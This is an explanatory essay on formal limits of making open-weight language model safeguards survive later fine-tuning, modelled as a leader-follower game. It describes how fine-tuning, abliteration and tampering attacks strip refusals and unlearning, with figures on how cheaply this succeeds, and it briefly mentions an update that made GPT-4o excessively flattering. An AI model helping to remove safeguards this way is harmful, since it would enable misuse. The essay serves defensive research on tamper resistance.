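# Formal limits on training a model to withstand an adversary's future optimization

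## What does it mean for a model to withstand training that happens after its release?

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download the "open-weight" model, run it on their own hardware and alter it. Before release, developers usually train safeguards into a model so that it refuses to help with a weapon or a cyberattack, or lacks the knowledge to help. Tamper resistance is how well such a safeguard survives later changes to the weights.

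The change to a released model that matters most here is further training. The developer stops training the weights once they are published, but anyone who downloads them can continue with different data and for a different purpose. Both use the same optimization procedure, so mathematics can help determine whether the effects of the developer's training can last.

### How training works

Training begins with a loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs are far from the wanted ones. For a language model the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct text. The gradient of the loss records, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way downhill and then repeats:

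new θ = θ − η × (gradient of the loss at θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. Pretraining runs this loop from a random starting point over trillions of words and word fragments. It accounts for most of the expense and most of the model's knowledge.

Fine-tuning uses the same loop as the original training, but it starts from an already trained model and uses far fewer examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) write it as a search for the change Δθ to the model's weights θ that minimizes its loss on the new examples. The formula is the same whether those examples are customer-service replies or answers to dangerous questions. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small added matrices, which takes much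 less memory and allows large models to be fine-tuned on modest hardware.

The learning rate has an upper limit, and one formula for it recurs throughout the subject. Take a single weight at distance d from its best value, with a loss of ½Ld². The constant L is the curvature, meaning how fast the slope changes. The slope at distance d is Ld, so one step of gradient descent turns d into d − ηLd:

new d = (1 − ηL) × d

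With L = 10 and η = 0.05, each step halves the weight's distance from the optimum. With η = 0.1, which is 1/L, a single step reaches the optimum. With η = 0.15, each step overshoots the optimum but still halves the distance. With η = 0.25, each step multiplies the weight's offset from the optimum by −1.5, so the weight moves further away every time. Training diverges when η exceeds 2/L, which is 0.2 here.

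A real model has many weights, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in every direction in which they can move together. The same learning rate η applies in all these directions, so the largest curvature limits η and slows progress along the flatter ones. Suppose the largest curvature is 100 and another direction has curvature 1. With η = 0.01, each step removes 1% of the remaining distance along the flatter direction, so halving that distance takes 69 steps. If the largest curvature rises to 10,000 and η falls in proportion, halving it takes about 6,900 steps.

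The loss of a neural network is not quadratic, so the rule holds only approximately and only near a given point. But classical results extend the dependence on curvature to smooth losses, again with 1/L as the standard learning rate. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) draw on these results in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* and try to turn this dependence into a defence by raising the curvature before release.

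### Why safeguards come off

Experiments by Qi and colleagues in 2023 made the problem widely known. Fine-tuning on 10 to 100 harmful examples largely removed the safety training of Llama-2, an open model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's servers. The developers had used thousands or millions of data points for that safety training. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough, and the fine-tuning cost less than $0.20. The altered models also complied with harmful requests that were not in the examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction-following datasets with nothing harmful in them weakened the safeguards too, though less.

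Later work found that accidental loss of safety can be quite severe. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. Their explanation is that safety training leaves harmful knowledge in place and teaches the model to route it towards a refusal. This routing depends on only a few directions in weight space, concentrated in the last layers, and the harmless fine-tuning disturbs them. In the final layer, curvature rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style opening cut the unsafe share by 50% with no further training, which would be hard to explain if the model had lost the ability to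 recognize a harmful request.

Guo and colleagues tested a common rival explanation, that the damage comes from a few outlying examples whose gradients oppose the safety training. They compared the most conflicting examples, the least conflicting ones, and a random set. All three did comparable damage, so such conflict cannot be necessary. Other explanations remain open, and several could be true together. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists some: safety training may act mainly on the first few words of an answer, or on a sparse set of weights, or the large amount of pretraining data may pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

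Standard methods for removing knowledge from a model, known as unlearning, have done little better in practice than teaching it to refuse, although removal should be sturdier because no knowledge would be left for fine-tuning to expose. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone state-of-the-art safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps. They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make the attacker's work harder. On that view, the sensible quantity to study is how much work an attack takes.

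### The attacker's position

In the usual threat model, a defender settles on a model's weights and publishes them, and an attacker then trains them towards a harmful goal. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing tamper resistance, gives this attacker full access to the weights and internal activations, and lets the attacker try many settings and keep the best. Filters on the model's inputs or outputs don't stop the attacker, because a user who runs the model can delete them.

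After releasing a model's weights, the defender cannot recall or correct every copy. When users found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had made it excessively flattering, the company went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI cannot roll back in this way. Copies already downloaded stay in use whatever the developer later learns.

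The attacker cannot afford to pretrain a model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, written when OpenAI was deciding whether to release gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has technical skill, can gather specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not build a model of that level from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the model until its refusal rate on unsafe requests was nearly 0%, while keeping its general capabilities. Rosati and colleagues also exclude attackers who can train a model from scratch, as well as those who can distil the model by training a new one on its outputs.

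Seven figures is a generous upper estimate of an attack's budget. Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack of thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they leave open whether training data is hard enough to obtain to be a meaningful obstacle. A defence that multiplied that cost by ten or a hundred would raise it only to hundreds or thousands of dollars.

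### Measuring what the release gives away

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) defines the defender's aim and presents an early algorithm for pursuing it. The definition compares the released model with one of the same design whose weights are random. The defender succeeds if an attacker gains nothing by starting from the released model instead of the random one.

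Their measure for an attacker short of data, here called the data advantage, is the following difference:

data advantage with n examples = max over f in F of M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max over f in F of M(f(θʳ, Dₙ))

Dₙ is a set of n examples of the harmful task, θ is the released weights, and θʳ is the random weights. Each f is a way of adapting a model, such as fine-tuning with a particular learning rate and batch size. F is the set of all the adaptations the attacker can search, so its size roughly reflects the attacker's resources. M scores the adapted model on the harmful task, and a higher score means a more capable model. The two maxima are the best scores the attacker finds from each starting point. If the best score with 100 examples is 70% from the released weights and 30% from the random ones, the data advantage is 40 percentage points.

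When harmful data are cheap this measure stops being useful, since even a random model may learn the task in the end. What the released weights then save is computation:

compute advantage at level p = C(F, θʳ, p) − C(F, θ, p)

C is the amount of computation needed to reach performance p by methods in F, measured in training steps, arithmetic operations or hours. A positive value is the computation that the attacker saves by downloading the model. For desirable tasks, the developer wants both advantages to be large, because they are the reason for publishing a pretrained model. For the harmful task, an ideal defence brings both to zero or below, so that the attacker does no better with the model than by starting from scratch.

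If F includes the option to discard the released weights and train from randomly drawn ones, the data advantage cannot be negative. An attacker who finds the released weights worse than random ones can take that option, so the first maximum in the data advantage is at least as high as the second. Even zero is a demanding target for a language model. The ability to read English gives the released weights a head start on any harmful task in English, so a model that stays useful for other things will probably keep some advantage on the harmful one.

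### The ceiling set by the alternatives

The same reasoning limits what any defence can cost an attacker, however good it is. A rational attacker takes the cheapest route:

attacker's cost = the smallest of (retraining the defended model, training from scratch, retraining an unprotected model of similar ability)

Raising the first cost above the other two gives no further protection. For an attacker who cannot afford pretraining, the relevant comparison is with the cost of using an unprotected model. Henderson and colleagues argue that restricting access to a model fails if even one equally capable model is open, because malicious users will turn to it. The same argument applies to tamper resistance.

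How soon an attacker can find an undefended alternative depends on how closely open models follow closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap as the time between the day a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score and December 3, 2026. The gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American one. If a developer at the closed frontier had released the weights of its best model that day with a flawless defence, the defence would have been useful for about three months, assuming the gap held steady and the next open model to catch up had no defence of its own. A developer in Amazon's position has less to gain, since an attacker who found Ergo hard to retrain could switch to Kimi immediately, unless Kimi's developer had protected it too.

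Those figures come from an index of general ability, and open models can lag further in a dangerous specialism. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) puts the best open model, GLM-5.3, level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the institute's own tests on slightly older models. It gives a gap of four to seven months, narrower than the six to ten months the institute had measured through most of 2025. A delay of a few months is much less than the word "safeguard" suggests, but it may still be worth having, for instance to patch software before attackers can use a new capability against it.

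Wallace and colleagues assessed gpt-oss by how much it would add to what an attacker could already download. On most of their biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They had not fine-tuned the other models for harm, so if anything they underestimated the alternatives. The argument is troubling because each unprotected release reduces how much harm any later defence can prevent, and no one can take such a release back.

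### Accidents and attacks

Much of the disagreement over whether defences work comes from confusing two situations, which Rosati and colleagues call the safety regime and the security regime. In the safety regime, nobody is trying to remove the safeguard. For example, a company fine-tunes a model on its own documents and the model loses its refusals as a side effect, as in the experiments with harmless data. In the security regime, a motivated person wants the safeguard gone and will change methods until it is. Hossain and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between accidental and malicious tampering.

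The safety and security regimes differ partly in whether the person fine-tuning the model cooperates. A well-meaning company can mix safety examples into its data or choose a gentler training method. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA slowed the early loss of refusals, although the protection weakened as the amount of fine-tuning data grew. An attacker will do none of this, so the protection depends entirely on what the developer did to the weights before release. A defence that survives a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning may therefore be a real improvement in the safety regime but close to worthless in the security regime. The ceiling argument applies only to the security regime, because a company that wants its chatbot to keep refusing has no reason to look for an unprotected model.

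### Two yardsticks

Experiments on knowledge removed from a model mostly report accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge adjacent to the dangerous kind, because publishing the dangerous knowledge would itself do harm. Unlearning reduced the accuracy of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biosecurity questions, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

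Tamper resistance is best judged by post-attack accuracy, the model's score after the attacker has trained it. The defender wants this score to be low. A score near 25% suggests that the model lacks the knowledge to help. A high score is weaker evidence that the model can help because, as Li and colleagues note, a model can know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan. A low score also does not rule out misuse by an attacker who supplies the facts. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them effectively when given a relevant text.

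Work on refusals uses the attack success rate instead. *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test suite, defines it as the percentage of test prompts that elicit the harmful behaviour, and uses a classifier to judge each case. The rate therefore depends on what the classifier counts as success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to state whether success means a breach of policy, useful help, a completed task or any answer other than a refusal. It also asks whether they count single answers or requests with at least one success among several attempts. That choice alone can greatly change the rate. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 65% of the time. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cites a survey that found no consensus on how to judge success, so rates from different papers may not be comparable.

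An attack can also achieve a high success rate by leaving the model compliant with every request but too damaged to give useful answers. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by at most a tenth of its original value. They still found a highly effective attack on each of the 21 open-weight models they examined, with harmfulness scores above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score measures how compliant, specific and convincing an answer is, so 0.74 does not mean that 74% of the requests succeeded.

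## How does this become a leader-follower game, and does a best defence exist?

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action and a follower then chooses a reply. According to Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, the leader must be unable to back out of the commitment, and the follower must see it before moving. Publishing a model's weights meets both requirements, because the developer cannot recall the copies and the attacker can read every number in them. The developer, as defender, is therefore the leader, and the attacker is the follower.

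Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the leader-follower model in 1934 to study competition between two firms that sell the same product. Suppose the price is 12 minus the total quantity on sale, and production costs nothing. If the firms choose their quantities at the same time, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one firm commits first, it makes 6 units, and the other firm's best reply is to make 3. The price falls to 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9. Moving first helps this leader because the follower has to adapt to the leader's 6 units. A developer who publishes a model's weights also moves first, but the follower in that case aims to undo the developer's defence.

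### Players, moves and payoffs

The defender first chooses which weights θ to release. The attacker then chooses an attack a, which specifies the training data, the method and the number of steps, and turns θ into new weights. The game ends after the attacker's move.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) sets out the payoffs for fine-tuning attacks. The defender wants the released model to score well on safety and capability, and to keep its high safety score after the attack. The attacker wants to lower the safety score as far as possible with a reasonable amount of computation, for example 500 fine-tuning steps.

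The released weights affect post-attack harm only because the attacker has a limited budget and must start from them. Without this limit, the attacker could reach any setting of the weights and would pick the most harmful one, whatever the defender had released. The defender's choice would then have no effect on post-attack harm, so the best move would be to ignore tampering and release the most useful model.

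*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) gives a fuller version, in which the attacker also cares about the cost of the attack and the damage it does to the model. Its subject is abliteration, an attack that edits the weights to suppress the model's internal signal for refusal, but the same payoffs make sense for fine-tuning:

attacker's payoff = success rate − λ × (shortfall in usefulness below τ) − cost of the attack

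The threshold τ is the usefulness that the attacker wants the altered model to keep, and λ is the attacker's penalty for each point below it. If usefulness is scored from 1 to 10, with τ = 6 and λ = 0.5, a harsh attack might succeed on 90% of harmful requests, leave a usefulness of 5 and use resources valued at 0.05. Its payoff is then 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.35. A milder attack that succeeds on 60%, uses the same resources and keeps usefulness above 6 has no penalty, so its payoff is 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 and the attacker chooses it.

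A defender facing such an attacker can therefore gain by making the worst attacks require more resources or damage the model's other abilities, even if harmful training still succeeds. Hossain and colleagues describe a defence that causes such damage, called self-degraded defense. It trains a model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, so that later training on harmful data also lowers its general capabilities.

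The defender in *Decoy Direction Optimization* minimizes the sum of the success rate of the attacker's best attack, a penalty if the released model's usefulness falls below some minimum, and the cost of making the defensive edit.

### The bilevel problem

The defender cannot evaluate a candidate θ without knowing how the attacker would respond to it. Written as mathematics, the defender's problem therefore has the attacker's problem inside it:

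minimize over θ: H(θ, a\*) + μ × K(θ)

where a\* solves: maximize V(θ, a) over all attacks a in the attacker's budget

H is the harm the model can do after the attack, K is the usefulness lost to the safeguard, and μ is the amount of harm the defender would accept to avoid losing one unit of usefulness. V is the attacker's payoff, and a\* is the attacker's best response to θ. This is a bilevel problem, because one of its constraints is that a\* must be the solution to a second optimization problem. A solution to the bilevel problem, called a Stackelberg equilibrium, consists of the best θ for the defender to commit to and the attacker's best response to that θ.

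The more familiar Nash equilibrium fits players who choose at the same time. Neither player could do better by changing their own action while the other's stays the same. The defender would thus compare candidate weights against one fixed attack, but in the bilevel problem the attack changes whenever the weights change.

A point can be the leader's best commitment without being a Nash equilibrium. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) uses the function f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y², where a leader picks x to make f small and a follower picks y to make it large. The point x = 0, y = 0 is not a Nash equilibrium, because if y stays at 0, f equals −x² and the leader can lower it by moving in either direction. But a follower who sees x will reply with y = 2.5x, which gives f = 5.25x². Any move away from 0 then raises f, so x = 0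 is the leader's best commitment. A developer who tested changes to a safeguard against only one recorded attack would make the same mistake as a leader who leaves 0 expecting y to stay fixed.

A Nash equilibrium may also fail to exist. Jin and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = sin(x + y), where at any pair of choices at least one player would do better by changing theirs. The sequential game still has a solution. Whatever x the leader commits to in trying to minimize f, the follower can choose y so that x + y = π/2, which gives f its highest value, 1. Every x is therefore an optimal commitment, even though it gives the leader the worst possible result. If the order of moves were reversed, the player minimizing f would get −1 every time. The existence of a best defence therefore doesn't guarantee a lasting one, which depends on how much harm remains at the optimum.

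### What commitment is worth

Commitment is more valuable when the players' interests are only partly opposed, as a small game shows. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, and higher payoffs are better.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

In simultaneous play, the leader prefers Top whatever the follower does, because Top gives the leader 2 instead of 1 if the follower plays Left, and 4 instead of 3 if the follower plays Right. The follower can work this out and plays Left to get 1 instead of 0, which leaves the leader with 2.

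If the leader can commit to Bottom, the follower's best reply is Right, and the leader gets 3. Merely announcing Bottom would not work, because a leader who expected Right would want to switch back to Top and get 4. The follower would foresee the switch and play Left. Conitzer analyses the same game with the leader's payoffs one point lower.

A leader who can commit to a probability for each row does better still. Suppose the leader plays Bottom with probability p and Top otherwise, and the follower knows p but must choose before seeing the row. The follower expects 1 − p from Left and p from Right. If p is above one half, the follower plays Right and the leader expects 4(1 − p) + 3p = 4 − p, which is 3.49 when p = 0.51. If p is below one half, the follower plays Left and the leader expects only 2 − p.

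Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that leadership is an advantage in general for leaders who can commit to odds in this way. The leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as those in the Nash and correlated equilibria of the simultaneous game. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal coordinates the players.

### Strong and weak equilibrium

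At exactly p = 0.5, the follower expects a payoff of 0.5 from either column and is indifferent between them. The leader expects 3.5 if the follower plays Right but only 1.5 if the follower plays Left. Committing to p = 0.5 therefore has no definite value for the leader without a rule for how the follower breaks ties.

*Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (Petruzziello, Fioravanti and Oliva, 2026), a study of how to contain a hijacked drone, sets out the two standard conventions for how the follower chooses among its best responses. In a strong (optimistic) Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower picks whichever best response suits the leader most, and in a weak (pessimistic) equilibrium, it picks whichever suits the leader least.

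Under the strong convention, the leader's best commitment in the example is the even mixture, which gives a payoff of 3.5. Under the weak convention, no best commitment exists, because the leader can get as close to 3.5 as they like but never reach it. They get 3.49 with p = 0.51 and 3.499 with p = 0.501, and the payoff keeps approaching 3.5 as p moves towards one half, but at one half it falls to 1.5.

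Researchers who study security games often adopt the strong convention. The usual justification is that the leader can break a tie with a tiny change in the odds. In the example, such a change makes the follower prefer Right and barely lowers the leader's payoff. *Decoy Direction Optimization* uses the weak convention, since its defender minimizes the largest loss over all of the attacker's best responses. This caution makes sense because the defender has no reason to expect an indifferent attacker to choose the milder attack. In the earlier numerical example, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.3 gives the harsh attack a payoff of 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.55, the same as the milder attack. The attacker is then indifferent, but the defender faces a success rate of either 90% or 60%.

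### When a best defence exists

The strong problem has an optimum under mild conditions. Suppose that the possible releases and the possible attacks each form a closed and bounded set, meaning one that includes its own edges and does not stretch to infinity, and that both players' payoffs change continuously with θ and a. If a sequence of pairs, each made up of a release and a best response to it, converges to some pair, then the attack in that limiting pair is also a best response. Otherwise, some other attack would be strictly better against the limiting release, and by continuity it would also be better against releases late in the sequence. The pairs of a release and a best response therefore form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function always reaches its minimum on such a set.

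The argument fails for the weak problem because new ties can appear at the limit. In the example, Right is the only best response for every p above one half. At one half, Left is also a best response, so the leader's worst case drops suddenly.

Either of two further conditions guarantees that the weak problem has a solution. The first is that the attacker has a single best response to every release. There are then no ties to break, so the strong and weak problems coincide and the optimum exists. The second is that the attacker wants only to cause harm. Tied attacks then do equal harm, so the defender does not care which one the attacker picks. The defender also cares about usefulness, but μ × K(θ) depends only on the release, so the attacker cannot change it. The problem becomes a minimax problem, in which the defender minimizes the largest harm the attacker can cause plus the usefulness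 lost. Jin and colleagues show that such a problem always has a solution when the payoff is continuous and both sets are closed and bounded. The weak problem can therefore lack a solution only when the attacker also cares about something else, such as cost or keeping the model capable.

Neural networks fit these conditions fairly well. The loss is a continuous function of the weights, though a count of successful answers can jump. The weights have no inherent bound, but a developer can impose one. Even without these conditions, a best defence always exists in practice, because computers store weights with finite precision. Only finitely many models of a given size therefore exist, and one of them must have the lowest worst-case loss. But the problem behind the missing optimum remains, because near a tie, a tiny difference in the release or a tiny mistake about what the attacker wants can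 cause a large change in harm.

The conditions hold exactly in the spam-filter game in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011), where the filter's owner is the leader and the email senders are the follower. The owner commits to a filter, and the senders rewrite their messages in response. The senders incur a loss when the filter handles a message in a way they don't want, plus a penalty for changing their messages that is proportional to the squared distance between the old and new versions in the filter's feature space. When several responses are equally good for the senders, the owner assumes they will choose the one that is worst for the owner, as in the weak convention.

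The existence proof depends on the squared distance. The senders' loss is convex, roughly bowl-shaped, and adding a squared distance makes it strictly convex, so it has exactly one lowest point. For each filter, the senders therefore have one best reply in the feature space. Several messages may correspond to that reply, but the filter treats them all alike, so ties no longer matter. The bilevel problem becomes an ordinary minimization with equations as constraints, and a solution gives a Stackelberg equilibrium. An attacker who fine-tunes a language model doesn't face a convex problem, so the proof does not apply there.

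Brückner and Scheffer also explain that playing a Nash equilibrium is safe for the filter's owner only if the adversary also plays it, the equilibrium is unique, and the adversary knows nothing about the filter before acting. The Stackelberg assumption that the adversary knows everything is somewhat pessimistic for a spam filter, because email companies do not publish their filters in full, but it is true for an open-weight model.

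### Why a lottery over releases does not help

In the worked example, randomizing raised the leader's payoff from 3 to almost 3.5 because the follower had to act before seeing which row came up. A developer could get a similar gain from preparing several differently defended models and releasing one at random only if the attacker also had to act before seeing which model was released.

In rock-paper-scissors, randomizing helps the leader only if the follower can't see the leader's move before replying. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1. A leader who announces odds of one third for each move, and keeps the actual move hidden, has an expected score of 0 against any follower. If the follower sees the move first, the leader loses every round and scores −1, whatever the odds.

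The same happens in the payoff table. If the leader tosses a fair coin between Top and Bottom and the follower sees the result, the follower plays Left against Top and Right against Bottom. The leader gets 2 half the time and 3 the other half, for an average of 2.5, whereas committing to Bottom outright gives 3. Conitzer states the general rule that a leader gains nothing by randomizing over which action to commit to, because the follower sees the result. The average over several commitments cannot be better than the best of them.

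Applying this rule to published weights is a short inference from Conitzer's argument. An attacker who holds the weights has the result of the draw, whatever the odds were. The guarantee of von Stengel and Zamir concerns leaders who can commit to odds, so it doesn't cover a developer who publishes weights. That developer is closer to the rock-paper-scissors player who has to show their hand, and may be worse off for moving first.

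Randomness does help defenders who can keep making new random choices. In *moving target defence*, the owner of a computer system switches between configurations, such as different operating systems or network addresses, so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (Li, Shen and Zheng, 2020) models this as a Stackelberg game in which the attacker knows the defender's switching probabilities and the previous configuration, but not the current one. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could rotate safeguards in the same way, but a company that has published the weights can't, because the attacker's copy doesn't change.

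A secret might still slow down an attacker with limited computing power. The weights determine which attack is best, but finding it may take work, and a developer could make the search longer by hiding how it chose the defence. This doesn't help against an attacker whose search is good enough to find the best attack anyway.

### When the follower is a training run

The game so far assumes that the attacker finds the best response. Nobody can compute that response for a large language model, so defences of this kind replace it with a short training run. Hossain and colleagues describe the best-known one, tampering attack resistance (TAR). Each step of its outer loop begins with an inner loop, in which a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model for several steps on harmful data. The defender then updates the released weights to lower the attacked model's safety loss. Another defence, Booster,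 simulates a single step of harmful training and penalizes the progress that step would make.

The defender's problem becomes:

minimize over θ: H(θ_T) + μ × K(θ)

where θ_T is the result of T steps of training from θ, and H is the harm that this trained model can do. If the learning rate, the data and their order are all fixed, each θ leads to one θ_T. There are no ties to break and the follower makes no choices, so strictly speaking the game has become an ordinary minimization with a complicated formula inside it. For a smooth loss, each gradient step is a continuous function of the weights, and so are T steps in a row. On a closed and bounded set, a best θ must then exist. The same is true if the attacker may choose the worst of finitely many such runs, because the largest of several continuous functions is also continuous.

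Existence comes almost for free here, but the optimum is a defence against those particular runs. How much it means for longer ones depends on how long the starting point keeps its influence. Take the single weight with quadratic loss from the previous section, with L = 10 and η = 0.05, and suppose the defender has placed it at distance d from the attacker's optimum. Each step halves the distance:

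distance after T steps = (1/2)^T × d

After ten steps, less than 0.1% of the distance remains. If the defender doubled d, the attacker could offset this with one more step. An attack that runs to completion ends in the same place wherever the defender started it. The defender can have a lasting influence only if the harmful loss is more complicated, for instance if it has several valleys and the released weights determine which one the attacker reaches, or if its curvature forces the attacker to take very small steps.

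Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, study losses with many minima. They find both the strong and the weak convention unrealistic for much of machine learning. The conventions assume that the follower chooses among its optimal solutions to help or hurt the leader, respectively. In their main example, tuning a model's settings, the follower is a training procedure that has no access to the leader's objective, so the optimization process determines which solution it reaches.

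Their replacement for a tie-breaking rule is a selection map, a function φ(x, y) that predicts where the follower will end up when the leader has chosen x and the follower starts from y. The predicted point must be stationary, meaning that the slope of the follower's loss is zero there. If y is already stationary, the prediction must be y itself. The natural example uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It follows the flow downhill from y until the slope vanishes and returns the end point.

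The flow always reaches such a point if the loss is smooth enough, rises to infinity in every direction, and has stationary points with a stable geometry. Roughly, this third condition means that the points form smooth surfaces that do not change type when x changes slightly. Arbel and Mairal show how the end point can become unstable, using a loss shaped like a Mexican hat, which has a circular valley of equally good minima. One small deformation shifts the valley and the end point slightly, but another turns the original end point into a saddle, from which the loss falls in some direction, so the end point jumps elsewhere. When the three conditions hold and the end point is a local minimum, it varies smoothly with x. The leader can then compute a hypergradient, the slope of its own objective with the follower's reaction included.

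A run of T steps is not a selection map, because it usually stops before the slope reaches zero. Arbel and Mairal prove that, under their assumptions, solutions based on T-step runs approach an equilibrium of the exact game as T grows without limit. An error remains for any fixed T, and they remove it by adding a correction to the leader's gradient.

Their game differs from a weight release because their leader's choice changes the shape of the follower's loss. In the simplest release game, the harmful loss is the same function of the weights whatever the defender does, and θ only sets the starting point. The defender has influence only through that starting point, which their formula holds constant. Their correction measures how the leader's choice alters the slope of the follower's loss, so here it would be zero. Their results are therefore a guide to the release game rather than a theorem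 about it. A defender might try to release weights at a saddle of the harmful loss, where gradient descent has no slope to follow. They rule this idea out, and their reason carries over to the release game. From almost every starting point the flow ends at a local minimum, so a small random nudge would nearly always be enough to get the attacker moving.

### Local solutions

The defender's search is also limited, because the outer loop changes the weights a little at a time and at best finds a θ that no small change would improve. Jin and colleagues define a version of this for games where the follower responds, called a local minimax point. At such a point, the follower cannot gain by a small move, and if the leader makes a small move, the follower has a nearby reply that leaves the leader no better off. The reply may be larger than the leader's move, but its size must shrink to zero as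 the leader's move does.

Jin and colleagues prove that some smooth payoffs on closed and bounded sets do not have even a local minimax point. They also prove that one exists when every local maximum of the follower's payoff is global and the payoff curves strictly downwards around it. Later work, including *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023), looks for better local definitions, which are needed because the exact definition requires the follower's problem to have a global solution.

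Jin and colleagues also studied a common training method in which the leader takes gradient steps downhill while the follower takes gradient steps uphill. They found that when the follower moves much faster than the leader, the points where this process settles are the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. This is a reason to give the follower many steps for each of the leader's. But the follower in their analysis continues from its last position, whereas a simulated attack on a released model restarts from the current weights each time.

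The best commitment overall can also be a point where gradient methods would never stop. Jin and colleagues show this with f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos(y). If the leader chooses x = 0, the follower's best replies are y = π and y = −π, which both give f = 1. If x rises slightly, the reply near π gives more than 1, and if x falls slightly, the reply near −π does, so x = 0 is the leader's best choice. Yet the slope of f with respect to x is about 0.63 at one reply and −0.63 at the other. A defender in this position who trains against one of the two attacks will do better against it by moving away from the optimum, but will become more vulnerable to the other.

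## How hard is it to compute the best defence exactly?

A best defence may exist even if no one has a practical way to find it. Computer scientists judge the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the length of its description. They call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps never exceeds a fixed power of that length. Doubling the length multiplies the number of steps by eight for a cubic algorithm, while adding a single symbol can double it for an exponential one.

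A defender may want to know whether a good enough defence exists, to find one, or to certify that a particular release withstands every attack. These tasks can differ greatly in difficulty, and their difficulty depends heavily on how complicated the attacker's problem is.

### Games small enough to list

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that if there is one follower and a table lists every action and payoff, a leader can compute in polynomial time the best odds to commit to. For each of the follower's actions, their method finds the odds that give the leader the highest payoff among those that make that action a best reply. Each of these searches is a linear program, a problem whose objective and constraints use only weighted sums, and computers can solve very large linear programs.

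In the earlier game of Top and Bottom, with p as the probability of Bottom, the leader solves two programs:

to make Left a best reply: maximize 2(1 − p) + p, subject to 1 − p ≥ p

to make Right a best reply: maximize 4(1 − p) + 3p, subject to p ≥ 1 − p

In both programs, p must lie between 0 and 1. The first has its optimum at p = 0, where the leader's payoff is 2, and the second at p = 0.5, where it is 3.5, so the leader commits to p = 0.5. The constraints allow ties, so the method computes the strong equilibrium, in which an indifferent follower chooses the action that is best for the leader.

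The task is even simpler for a developer who publishes weights, because choosing them at random gains nothing. The developer can find the follower's best reply to each row of the table and keep the row with the best outcome for the defence. But the table for a real model is too large to write down, because seven billion 16-bit weights have 2^112,000,000,000 possible settings and each needs its own row. The developer has to work from a much shorter description, such as a formula for the loss, and the results below measure difficulty relative to the length of that description.

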